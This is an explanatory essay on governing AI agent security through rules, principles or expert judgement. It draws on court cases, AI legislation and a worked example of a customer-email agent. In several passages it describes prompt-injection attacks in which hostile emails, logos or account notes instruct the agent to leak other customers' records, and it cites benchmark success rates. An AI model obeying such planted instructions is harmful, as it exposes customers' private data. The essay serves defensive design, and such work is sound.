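The financial crisis doesn't settle whether principles or rules work better, because detailed rules failed too. International rules on bank capital were long and mathematically detailed, yet they didn't keep banks safe. The United States relied more on detailed rules and also had a severe crisis. The British case is better evidence about supervision, and Schuett and colleagues make their support for principles conditional on supervision. The FSA could demand a bank's records and punish it, but it still asked too few hard questions. An AI developer that interprets its own policy, with no supervisor of comparable power, has even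 less protection against convenient interpretations.

### Judgement without enough experts

Most organisations that use AI agents have fewer specialists than a bank or an AI developer. For them, "use your judgement" often means following advice they find online. Christopher Bellman and Paul van Oorschot, computer scientists at Carleton University in Canada, studied whether readers can act on such advice. With David Barrera, they sorted about 1,000 published recommendations on the security of internet-connected devices by whether each one described a practice someone could carry out, and how much expertise that would take.

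Most of the recommendations were not specific practices of this kind, and a reader without technical training could follow very few of them. Many described a desired result, such as secure communication, without saying how to achieve it. A school administrator, unlike an expert, cannot turn that into a choice of protocol and settings. Much of the advice was meant for manufacturers, so it would be unfair to expect ordinary users to understand all of it. The study predates most advice on AI agents, but "limit the agent's permissions" has the same weakness for someone who does not know where the permissions are.

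Uneven expertise can exist inside a single company too. The head of security might refuse to let the email agent read old messages, and her deputy might approve the same request in five minutes while she is on holiday. One of them may be wrong, or they may have considered different risks, but it is a warning sign that the answer depends on who is on duty. A company can check for this with little effort by giving two people the same request separately and comparing their answers and reasons. If they disagree, the company should get a more experienced opinion and record the result so that the next person on duty does not have to start again.

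## Whether outsiders can check and enforce each approach

A written record of why someone refused the email agent access to old messages helps the next person on duty. Customers, auditors, regulators and courts could use it too, but they also need a written requirement against which they can judge the decision to be wrong. How much they can judge depends on how the company set that requirement.

| | Exact rule: "The agent's credentials expire after 15 minutes" | Principle: "The agent has only the access its task needs" | Judgement alone: the head of security decides |
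|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Can put it in a contract and prove a breach from the logs | Can put it in a contract, but may have to argue about what the task needs | Can ask for reasons, and leave if they are poor |
| Auditor | Reads a settings file | Has to judge the company's account of the task | Can confirm that somebody decided, but has no text for judging the decision |
| Regulator | Can penalise any breach | Can challenge clear failures, but needs experts for the rest | Needs some other legal duty to rely on |
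| Court | Can order the company to comply | Can award damages after a loss, but may be unable to enforce a general order | Can compare the decision with what a careful company would have done |

Two American cases show what courts do when the parties disagree about how much care is enough.

### A court can find a whole industry careless

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. The weather was fair around midnight on 8 March, so they passed the Delaware Breakwater without taking shelter. A gale blew up the next day, and each tug lost a barge. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of stronger winds on the evening of the 8th, but the only radios on the tugs belonged to the crew and did not work. Four other tows had taken shelter, most of them after hearing a milder forecast that morning.

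In 1932 a federal appeals court in New York held a tug owner liable for not supplying its tugs with radios, although only one company in the trade did so. The court also held the owner of the barges in tow liable, as the barges had leaked and had faulty pumps. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but wrote that an industry "never may set its own tests" and that "courts must in the end say what is required". Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* includes his opinion and a list of later cases.

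The case was easier to decide than those famous lines suggest. A suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and the master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard the evening forecast. Hand also found that there was "no custom at all", since some tugs had radios and others did not. So he did not have to decide whether a company is careless when it omits a precaution that nobody else takes.

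Later judges have applied the same reasoning to written standards. In 2023 a federal court in Wisconsin cited the case together with an earlier ruling that "even formal industry standards are not dispositive as to negligence liability". If the email agent leaked a customer's files, the company could offer its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate as evidence of care, but the certificate would not settle the matter unless a statute such as Ohio's gave it that effect. The customer's lawyer would look for a missing precaution that, like the radio, was cheap and already used by some companies. Keeping the agent away from privileged tools is a good candidate. The lawyer would struggle to argue that the company should have completely fixed prompt injection, because nobody has a complete fix.

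### A court can refuse to enforce "reasonable" security

LabMD was a laboratory that tested samples for cancer. In 2005 somebody, probably the billing manager, installed a file-sharing program on the billing manager's work computer, against company policy. She shared her documents folder, which for a time held a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. A security company called Tiversa downloaded the file in 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services. When that failed, Tiversa later arranged for the file to reach the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator.

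The FTC found LabMD's security inadequate as a whole, and in 2016 it ordered the company to run a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The order listed parts of the programme, including a risk assessment, reasonable safeguards and oversight of vendors, according to National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC LabMD Order*.

A federal appeals court cancelled the order in June 2018. In the court's opinion, *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), Judge Gerald Tjoflat imagines the FTC returning to court because LabMD has not adopted some measure, "x". LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme does not need x, and the FTC's equally qualified expert disagrees. The judge cannot choose between them, because the order does not mention x or explain what "reasonably designed" means. Siding with the FTC would add x to the order after the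 fact. The FTC could then come back for y and z, until the court was in effect managing LabMD's security. Tjoflat concluded that the order was too vague to carry penalties of up to $41,484 per violation, or per day for continuing violations.

The ruling gives critics of principles only limited support. The court assumed, without deciding, that poor security could break the law. As TeachPrivacy explains, this seems to have avoided a conflict with another appeals court's ruling in an FTC case against the hotel company Wyndham. The FTC kept its authority over data security. Tjoflat also wrote that a narrow order requiring LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs could have been easy to enforce.

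The two cases are compatible. Hand looked back at one loss and asked whether one device would have prevented it, whereas the FTC wanted to govern LabMD's whole security programme for at least 20 years, with a penalty for each mistake. A principle can therefore support a claim for damages after a breach and still be too vague for an order meant to prevent the next one. This is a serious weakness in AI security, where the first breach may do most of the harm. A court ruling left the FTC little choice but to move towards deciding requirement by requirement. In January 2020 it announced that its new orders would name particular safeguards, such as encryption and access controls, while keeping the general duty to run a security programme.

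### Who decides what is enough under current AI law

Lawmakers have written security duties for AI in several ways, and they leave different people to decide how much security is enough.

| Text | Security requirement | Who decides what is enough | What an auditor would judge against |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An "appropriate" level of cybersecurity | The vendor first, then national authorities and courts | The Act's own wording, until a harmonised standard is ready |
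| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | An "adequate" level of cybersecurity protection | The developer first, then the European Commission and courts | The Act's wording, or the code of practice if the developer signed it |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework that covers the security of unreleased model weights | Mostly the developer | The developer's own framework |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A published framework that covers cybersecurity | Mostly the developer | The framework and the Act's requirements for it |
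| White House accord | Internal controls and an outside auditor | The companies | Nothing with legal force |

In the EU, the vendor of an agent that ranks job applications would normally assess its own product, and a national authority could inspect it later. The AI Act names some attacks that the vendor has to consider, including data poisoning, but doesn't specify how well the product must resist them. Two honest experts could disagree about whether the product's cybersecurity is "appropriate", as in the imagined LabMD hearing.

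The EU's *code of practice for general-purpose models*, from July 2025, gives the Commission more to check. A developer that signs it must state which kinds of attackers its security should withstand, and the list must include insiders and non-state outside groups. The developer then adopts listed measures, such as encrypting model weights, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. The Commission can therefore check for a particular measure, while developers can still use a better method if they have one. Signing is voluntary. Meta declined, so it has to show in some other way that its protection is adequate.

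*SB 53*, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering, but the law sets no minimum level of protection. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This partly solves the problem in LabMD, because the developer supplies the details and a court can hold the developer to what it wrote.

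However, the law also gives developers a reason to promise little. A promise of "industry-leading security" is much harder to break than a promise to review access to model weights every month. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The public would therefore find out if a developer weakened a commitment, as Anthropic did with its policy in February, but the law would not necessarily prevent the change.

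*SB 315*, which the governor of Illinois signed in July 2026, closely follows the Californian law but adds independent audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move away from relying only on developers' own documents and reports. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties follow a year later, according to Wilson Sonsini. From then on, each large developer must hire an auditor every year and give it access to unredacted material.

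Lawyers already disagree about what the auditors will examine. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of compliance with all the developer's duties under the Act. DLA Piper (2026) quotes wording that limits the audit to the section on frameworks, which seems the safer reading because the wording comes from the statute. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that, within that section, the auditor has to say whether the developer "substantially complied". A developer that kept nearly all of a modest set of promises could therefore get a good report.

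The audit method is also open to interpretation. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes the Act as requiring auditors to work in line with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have long had such standards, but Gekker and colleagues were still proposing audit protocols for AI companies as a project in the month the governor signed the law. There is about a year left to write the method that auditors will be required to follow.

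Illinois can impose civil penalties on a developer that breaks the law, but LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) notes that the Act gives private parties no right to sue. A customer harmed by an insecure model would have to rely on a contract or negligence law, and a negligence claim would depend on Hand's question about what a careful company would have done.

Outsiders have much less power under the *White House accord* of 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though NDTV Profit reported that President Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor might still do useful work, but the government could not use the accord to make a company act on the findings. At most, a company that falsely claimed to follow the accord might face a complaint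 for deceiving consumers under existing law.

### An audit standard that let weak audits pass

The value of the Illinois audits will depend on how precisely someone defines a good audit. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) gives a cautionary example from forensic science. It examines ASB 018, a 2020 standard for auditing the software that US crime laboratories use to interpret mixed DNA samples. The software calculates how much better the evidence fits one explanation, such as the suspect's DNA being present, than another. Laboratories must test it before using it in criminal cases, partly to learn which kinds of sample it handles reliably.

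The researchers listed everything the standard says laboratories "shall" do and compared it with five audit reports, more than 280 pages in all. They gave each ambiguous requirement its most permissive reading. All five audits could pass on that reading, but all fell short of what the standard was meant to achieve.

| Aim of the standard | Wording that let audits fall short | What happened in the audits |
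|---|---|---|
| Test the software together with the analyst who uses it | Laboratories shall "consider" the effect of wrong estimates | In one audit, analysts underestimated the number of people in 25 of 40 five-person samples. Two other laboratories gave the software the correct number. |
| Judge results against criteria set in advance | Laboratories shall "address" accuracy | One laboratory found false negative rates of up to 16% and concluded that the software performed "as expected". |
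| Test enough samples | Laboratories shall perform "sufficient" studies | To check that repeated runs agreed, one laboratory used a single four-person sample and another used eight mixtures. |
| Find the limits of safe use | No duty to state the limits | No audit used the observed failures to rule out any type of sample. |

These gaps matter because judges rely on the audits. One federal court counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting the software's results. In two other cases, courts excluded results because the samples fell outside the range established by the laboratory's own audit. The written limit allowed judges to make that decision without training in genetics.

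The study's five reports all concern the same program, STRmix, and come from a voluntary database, although 91 US laboratories use the program. Three of the audits predate the standard, and only one of the five reports claims to comply with it. A strict inspector might have failed some reports that the researchers passed. The study therefore shows what the standard's wording allows, but not how often auditors abuse it or whether a stricter standard would have led to better audits.

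Its point about wording applies well to AI security. A company could "consider" prompt injection in a ten-minute meeting and "address" it by adding a line to a risk register. ETSI's "proportionate protections" and the EU's "appropriate" cybersecurity are similarly loose. The problem may be even worse for AI agents. A laboratory can mix DNA from known people and check whether the software gets the right answer, but an assessor of the email agent can try only some attacks, and an attacker will look for the ones the assessor left out.

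Jin and colleagues recommend that a standard specify who does each task, the least that person must do, and the steps on which later ones depend, but they do not conclude that it has to fix every number. A laboratory could still choose its own acceptable error rate, for example, as long as it stated the rate clearly enough for a test to show that the software had failed. For the email agent, a standard could require the company to write down, before any testing, how many hostile emails out of 1,000 may succeed in extracting a file. The company would still choose the limit, and an outsider could check the test results against it.

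### Whether records, assessors and publication are enough

Supporters of principles are partly right that outsiders do not need exact rules if experts record their reasoning, independent assessors examine it and somebody publishes the findings. The UK's approved test facilities work broadly this way. However, each of these three safeguards can fail.

*Recorded reasoning* helps only if the record contains what an outsider needs. The DNA laboratories wrote long reports, but often described their samples only as "varying" in important respects, so a reader could not tell which kinds they had tested. Some left out the data behind their claims. The standard required laboratories to document their audits, but did not list the details a third party would need to check them. A company could produce an equally long and unhelpful file on its email agent. The file should at least state what the company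 decided, what evidence it relied on, and what result would have changed the decision.

*Independent assessors* can catch what a company would rather overlook. In at least one of the DNA audits, the software's developer appears to have done some or all of the auditing, which the standard did not clearly forbid. Illinois has stronger protections. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year. Independent assessors also need skill and a clear task. Some outside scanners certified Rahaman and colleagues' shop despite its flaws.

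There may also be too few qualified auditors. Four of the largest developers used the same company, Irregular, for their cyber tests. If paid testing counts as a financial interest, the people who know these systems best could not audit them; otherwise, some auditors may judge arrangements they helped set up.

*Published findings* let customers and researchers notice what the assessor missed, but a full account of a developer's defences would also help thieves. Illinois compromises by requiring only a "high-level summary" within 30 days of the developer receiving the report. A customer could learn from it that the auditor found the developer substantially compliant, but would learn very little about whether anyone could steal the weights. A better summary would list the commitments the auditor tested, the number the developer had kept, and the serious problems that remained unresolved, without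 describing how to exploit them.

Secrecy is harder to justify for the requirements themselves. On 9 September 2026, a group of organisations asked the White House to publish the voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews the most advanced models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). If the framework stays confidential, outsiders who learn that a model passed the review cannot tell how demanding the review was.

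The three safeguards work best when they start from a commitment specific enough that others can show it was broken. Suppose the company commits to letting no more than one in 1,000 hostile test emails extract a file, and to switching off the agent's drafting if more succeed. An assessor who chooses the test emails can show that the company missed its target, and a customer can read the result. A court could enforce the commitment if it were in a contract, although the two experts from the LabMD hearing might still disagree about whether one in 1,000 is strict enough.

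## One AI agent secured under each approach

Whether a company can tolerate one successful attack in 1,000 depends on what the agent can do afterward. The same agent can have very different powers under the three approaches, as in this invented case.

A firm with 300 employees rents building equipment to 40,000 customers, who send it about 600 emails a day on invoices, deliveries and deposits. It buys an AI agent that reads each email, looks up the customer's account record and sends a reply. The email agent in earlier examples mostly wrote drafts, but nobody checks this agent's replies before they go out. The firm is certified to ISO/IEC 27001 and has a head of security with one deputy.

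She worries most about an outsider who emails a question about an invoice and hides in the email an instruction for the agent to look up a rival builder's account and include the details in its reply. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* gives a similar example, in which a prompt tricks a data-lookup agent into sending raw customer records instead of a summary.

### Following the standards

The security team treats the agent as a significant change, so the certified programme requires a new risk assessment. The team adds the agent to the programme's scope and reviews the existing controls.

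| Part of the deployment | What the programme covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's account | Approval and regular review of its access | Which records the agent may open for a particular email |
| The vendor | A security check and contract terms | Whether the vendor must give notice before changing the model |
| Logs | A record that the agent opened an account | Which email led it to do so |
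| Incidents | A procedure and people to run it | How to stop the agent and cancel its access |
| Outgoing data | Measures against leaks | How to tell a proper reply about an account from a leak |
| Hostile emails | Protection against malware | Instructions aimed at the model |

The existing programme gives the agent its own account and has someone review that account's access. Without a programme, a hurried team might have given the agent a fixed key to the customer database. NIST warns that such keys often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs.

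The team turns to newer documents for guidance on hostile emails. ISO/IEC 27090 has advice on prompt injection, and ETSI's European Standard limits an agent's permissions to what its function requires. This agent's function is to answer any customer about any account, so the team gives it access to all 40,000 records. An assessor might well accept that reading of the standard, but a hostile email could then trick the agent into sending out any customer's details.

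The team also buys a filter whose vendor claims it stops 99% of hostile emails. An auditor can confirm that the filter is running, and the risk register now lists a control against prompt injection.

### Why a filter score is not a security level

Suppose that every hostile email has a 1% chance of getting past the filter, that the attempts are independent, and that any email that gets through misleads the agent. If an attacker sends 500, the chance that the filter stops them all is 0.99 multiplied by itself 500 times, or about 0.7%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

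1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

An attacker can send 500 emails with a short script. Even much better filters leave a noticeable risk.

| Share of attempts the filter stops | Chance that at least one of 500 succeeds | Average number of successes |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.3% | 5 |
| 99.9% | 39.4% | 0.5 |
| 99.99% | 4.9% | 0.05 |

To bring the chance below 1%, the filter would have to miss fewer than one email in about 50,000.

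The independence assumption ignores how similar the attempts are. If the attacker sends 500 copies of the same email and the filter always treats identical emails alike, it will stop all of them or none, so the chance of a success is still 1%. Real attempts fall between this case and full independence, because many are variations on the same idea. Published tests of models show the effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic published the figures for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, in the safety report that accompanied the model.

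| Model tested | Success rate per attempt | Number of attempts | At least one success, if independent | At least one success, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding tasks | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |

In the Opus 5 test, about 45 of 8,000 attempts succeeded, all of them in 13 of the 40 scenarios. In each of the other 27, all 200 attempts failed. The firm cannot tell from an average success rate which group its own agent resembles.

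The assumption can also make the firm look safer than it is, because attackers learn from their failures and the filter's 99% may well come from a fixed set of known attacks. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), filters usually miss fully developed attacks, which increasingly resemble the tricks fraudsters use on people. One example, an email posing as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring, worked in 50% of tests. An attacker who writes that well could get the firm's data with the first or second email.

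The filter is still useful as an alarm, since the firm can see from a burst of blocked emails that somebody is attempting an attack. But according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI shares David C's doubt that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed, so the firm should plan for some attacks to succeed.

Limiting the agent's permissions leaves the 99.3% unchanged but makes a successful attack much less harmful. Suppose ordinary software lets the agent open only the record of the customer who wrote, and reply only to the address on file. A misled agent can then send the attacker only his own account details. If he forges another customer's address, that customer gets an unexpected email about their own invoice. This protection depends on the software working properly, which the firm can test far more thoroughly than a model's reaction to every possible sentence.

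### Working from principles

The head of security could have reached those limits without any filter score, starting from least privilege and the separation of untrusted input from sensitive actions. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a simple test. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

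- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with outsiders.

A session here means the work a model does before clearing what it has read. The firm's agent has all three properties because it reads strangers' emails, opens account records and sends replies. Meta uses an email assistant as its example and gives three ways to remove a property, which would apply to the firm's agent as follows.

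| Properties kept | Change to the agent | Effect on the firm |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | It reads email only from trusted senders. | Most customers get no answer, and a known customer could still be hostile. |
| A and C | It has no access to account records. | It can explain opening hours but not an invoice. |
| A and B | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. | Checking 600 replies at 30 seconds each takes five hours a day. |

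Meta says that an agent that needs all three properties should not work autonomously and should at least have a person's approval or another reliable check. But approval does not rule out leaks. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) discusses an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts responses. Even if a person must approve each response before sending, the agent has already read sensitive records, which could still leak by another permitted route.

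The head of security therefore looks for a design that needs less checking. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once a large language model (LLM) agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this requirement with current models, so they recommend agents built for a narrow task and describe six design patterns.

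| Pattern | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. | Requests that are not on the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The agent fixes its steps before it reads any untrusted data. | The data can still change the content of a step, such as the text of a reply. |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. | That answer may be wrong. |
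| Dual LLM | One model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Another has tools and handles the text only as a sealed package. | The text inside the package may be hostile. |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data. | As with plan-then-execute, the content of a reply |
| Context-minimisation | The system removes the user's message before the model writes its answer. | The answer cannot respond to details in the message. |

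Plan-then-execute suits an assistant that takes orders from its owner. If she asks it to send today's schedule to her boss, it can commit to both steps before it opens the calendar. The approach suits this firm less well because the request comes from a stranger's email, so a hostile customer would determine the plan. The firm has to decide in advance what customers can ask for.

The head of security combines several patterns:

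1. A model without tools reads the email. It can return only one of 12 request types, such as "copy of an invoice", and an invoice number.
2. Ordinary software finds the account that matches the sender's address and fetches only the details needed for that request.
3. A second model, which never sees the email, writes the reply from the request type and those details.
4. Ordinary software sends the reply to the address on file.

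If the outsider's email leads the first model to request the rival builder's invoice, the software finds that the invoice belongs to another account and passes the case to a member of staff, so the attacker gains nothing. The design also fits Meta's option of sending only to trusted recipients, as long as the firm trusts each customer only with that customer's own data.

Some risk remains because the second model would read any delivery notes the customer wrote in the account record. An attacker could put an instruction in his notes that makes the agent insult him, then publish a screenshot. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss this kind of embarrassment in their example of a furniture shop's chatbot. The firm can prevent this version of the attack by keeping free-text notes away from the model.

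The design is also less convenient for staff, who still have to answer 150 of the 600 daily emails if the 12 request types cover the other 450. Another expert might have accepted more risk to automate those too, or insisted on human approval for everything. Reasoning this way, the head of security could also forget to test the backups or to decide how long to keep the logs, which the certified programme would have covered.

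### Sorting the requirements

With the mixed method, the firm keeps its certified programme as the baseline and uses the principles to find out what else the agent needs. It then writes exact rules wherever the risk is well understood and a test can show whether the agent complies.

| Requirement | Form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has its own account, and the firm reviews its access, installs patches and checks its supplier. | Baseline | These are the same for most business software. |
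| Its credentials expire after 15 minutes. | Rule | The firm knows what a thief could do with a stolen credential. |
| Ordinary software chooses the account and the recipient. | Rule | It works however the attacker words the email. |
| The model that reads emails has no tools. | Rule | An auditor can check the settings. |
| One customer's email must not expose another customer's data. | Principle | Nobody can list every way in which it might. |
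| The agent passes a case to a person when a wrong answer could do serious harm. | Principle | Staff are still learning which cases these are. |
| The filter | No fixed requirement | It will go out of date quickly. |

A principle can become a rule as the firm learns more. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and will inevitably be misled by some customers. Employers expect this, so they use ordinary software to cap the refunds. If the rental firm later lets its agent issue refunds for late deliveries, it might start by having a person approve each refund. After three months of records, it could write a rule that the payment software refuses any refund above $50.

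The agent can no longer access the 40,000 records it could reach under the standards approach. The head of security has less freedom than under the principles approach, because she must change a written rule before she can give the reading model a tool. The delay this causes is useful if a sales manager asks her for an exception on a Friday afternoon.

### When the vendor replaces the model

In the spring, the vendor replaces the model behind the agent. The new model writes better replies, but the firm does not know how easily a hostile email can mislead it.

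In tests that Anthropic reported in July 2026, an attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts ranged from 2.0% to 43.9%, depending on the model. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison, in which its own model did best. Its figures for its own models also show that replacing one model with another can improve security in one setting and weaken it in another. Without extra safeguards, attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 2.25% of the time when it operated a computer and 0.93% of the time when it used a web browser. For Claude Mythos 5, the figures were 0.82% and 29.7%. When Anthropic switched on its strongest safeguards for the browser tests, no attack on either model succeeded.

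The firm may not find figures for its own use. VentureBeat compared what developers had published about several models of early 2026 and found that Anthropic reported prompt-injection results for four settings, OpenAI for one, and Google for none. A result from another setting is a poor substitute. VentureBeat reports in another article that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the attacker had a 78.6% chance of succeeding by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards on.

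The times in this table are assumptions about a firm of this size.

| Approach | How the firm learns of the change | Who decides | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Its change procedure, if the vendor gives notice and staff consider the new model a significant change. Otherwise, perhaps the next audit. | The person who owns the risk | Two weeks, or up to a year if nobody notices |
| Principles | The head of security hears about it. | The head of security | A day or two after she hears, with no deadline |
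| Mixed | The contract requires 14 days' notice, and the firm's records list a new model as a reason for review. | The named owner | Before the new model reads any customer email |

If the vendor breaks the contract and says nothing, the mixed method has no special way to detect the change. The firm can reduce this risk by sending the agent the same test emails every week and checking for unexpected differences in its answers.

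During the review, the owner sends the new model 200 hostile emails of the kinds the firm expects. If none succeeds, the true success rate for such emails could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence and assuming independent attempts. A good result therefore doesn't justify loosening the permissions. The owner also checks whether the update has given the agent new powers. OpenAI warns that a connection that can only read data today may be able to change it after an update, and recommends blocking any new action until somebody has reviewed it.

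### When somebody publishes a new attack

A few weeks later, a researcher publishes a way to hide instructions in the company logo at the bottom of an email. The firm's filter scans only text, so it misses all of these emails, although it still stops 99% of the attacks in its vendor's test set.

| Approach | What the firm finds | Who decides | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Its threat monitoring picks up the attack, and the risk register shows that the firm relies on the filter. | The risk owner, who has to switch the agent off or wait for the filter's vendor | Days or weeks for an update, and years for a revised standard |
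| Principles | The attack can mislead the reading model, but a misled model can do no more than before. | The head of security, or her deputy if she is away | An hour, if either of them reads about it |
| Mixed | The same, and the record says which safeguards the decision relies on. | The named owner, with a named deputy | Within the five working days that the firm has set |

The expert working from principles may well be the fastest. The mixed method is slower because somebody has to write down the answer, but it still works if the expert is on holiday or has left the firm.

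The model's developer may respond as well. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* describes how OpenAI uses automated attackers to look for new attack techniques and trains updated models to resist the ones that work. The firm using the agent does not control when an update arrives, and the agent's owner has to review the agent again because the update is a new model.

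The decision would be harder if the researcher had found a way to change the address on a customer's file. Replies would then go to the attacker, and the safeguards outside the model would no longer protect that customer. Under the standards or principles approach, somebody would have to argue for switching off a popular service, whereas under the mixed method the firm has already written down when to stop, so the deputy can act at once. He has to both stop the agent and revoke its credentials because, as OpenAI points out, stopping an agent may leave its access tokens valid, and revoking a credential does not stop work already under way.

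### The working documents

The firm needs a short *decision record* for each important choice about the agent, perhaps ten in all. The baseline can stay in the certified programme's documents. Each record has a *named owner* with the authority to switch the agent off. Naming "the security team" is not enough, because everyone in the team can assume that somebody else is watching.

Each requirement also has an *expiry date*, perhaps two months away for a filter and much later for a durable requirement. A filter can lapse if nobody renews it, but a limit on the agent's access should never lapse because somebody forgot a date. For such limits, the firm can put the expiry date on the agent's permission instead. OpenAI similarly recommends extending an agent's authority for a limited time rather than permanently.

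Some *events force a review* before the expiry date, such as a new model, a new tool or a relevant attack. A *log of exceptions* records who may depart from a requirement, why and until when. Here is one completed entry, with invented names and results.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | The agent may answer invoice questions without a person's approval. |
| Conditions | Ordinary software selects the account from the sender's address and sends the reply only to the address on file. |
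| Principle | One customer's email must not expose another customer's data. |
| Reason | Checking every reply would take five hours a day. Under these conditions, a misled model can disclose only the customer's own details to that customer. |
| Evidence | On 3 December 2026, testers sent 200 hostile emails. Eleven misled the reading model. No reply contained another customer's data or went to the wrong address. |
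| Owner | Elena Ruiz, head of customer service. Deputy: Tom Marsh, IT. |
| Approval | Head of security, 7 December 2026 |
| Expiry | 7 June 2027. Without renewal, a person has to approve every reply. |
| Events that force a review | The vendor changes the model. The agent gains a tool, a data source or a request type. Somebody publishes an attack on a safeguard listed here. |
| When to stop | After one reply that exposes another customer's data, or credible evidence that an outsider can change an address on file. Ruiz or Marsh stops the agent and revokes its credentials. |
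| When to resume | The head of security has confirmed the repair, and testers have repeated the 200 emails without a leak. |
| Exceptions | No. 1: the agent may also reply to 14 new customers whose addresses staff have confirmed by phone but not yet added to the file. Approved by the head of security. Ends 18 December 2026. |

Ruiz runs the service and benefits when it answers more emails, so she cannot approve exceptions herself. If she keeps requesting the same exception, the firm should find out why. Staff may be taking too long to add new customers to the file, and fixing that delay would be safer than renewing the exception every two weeks.
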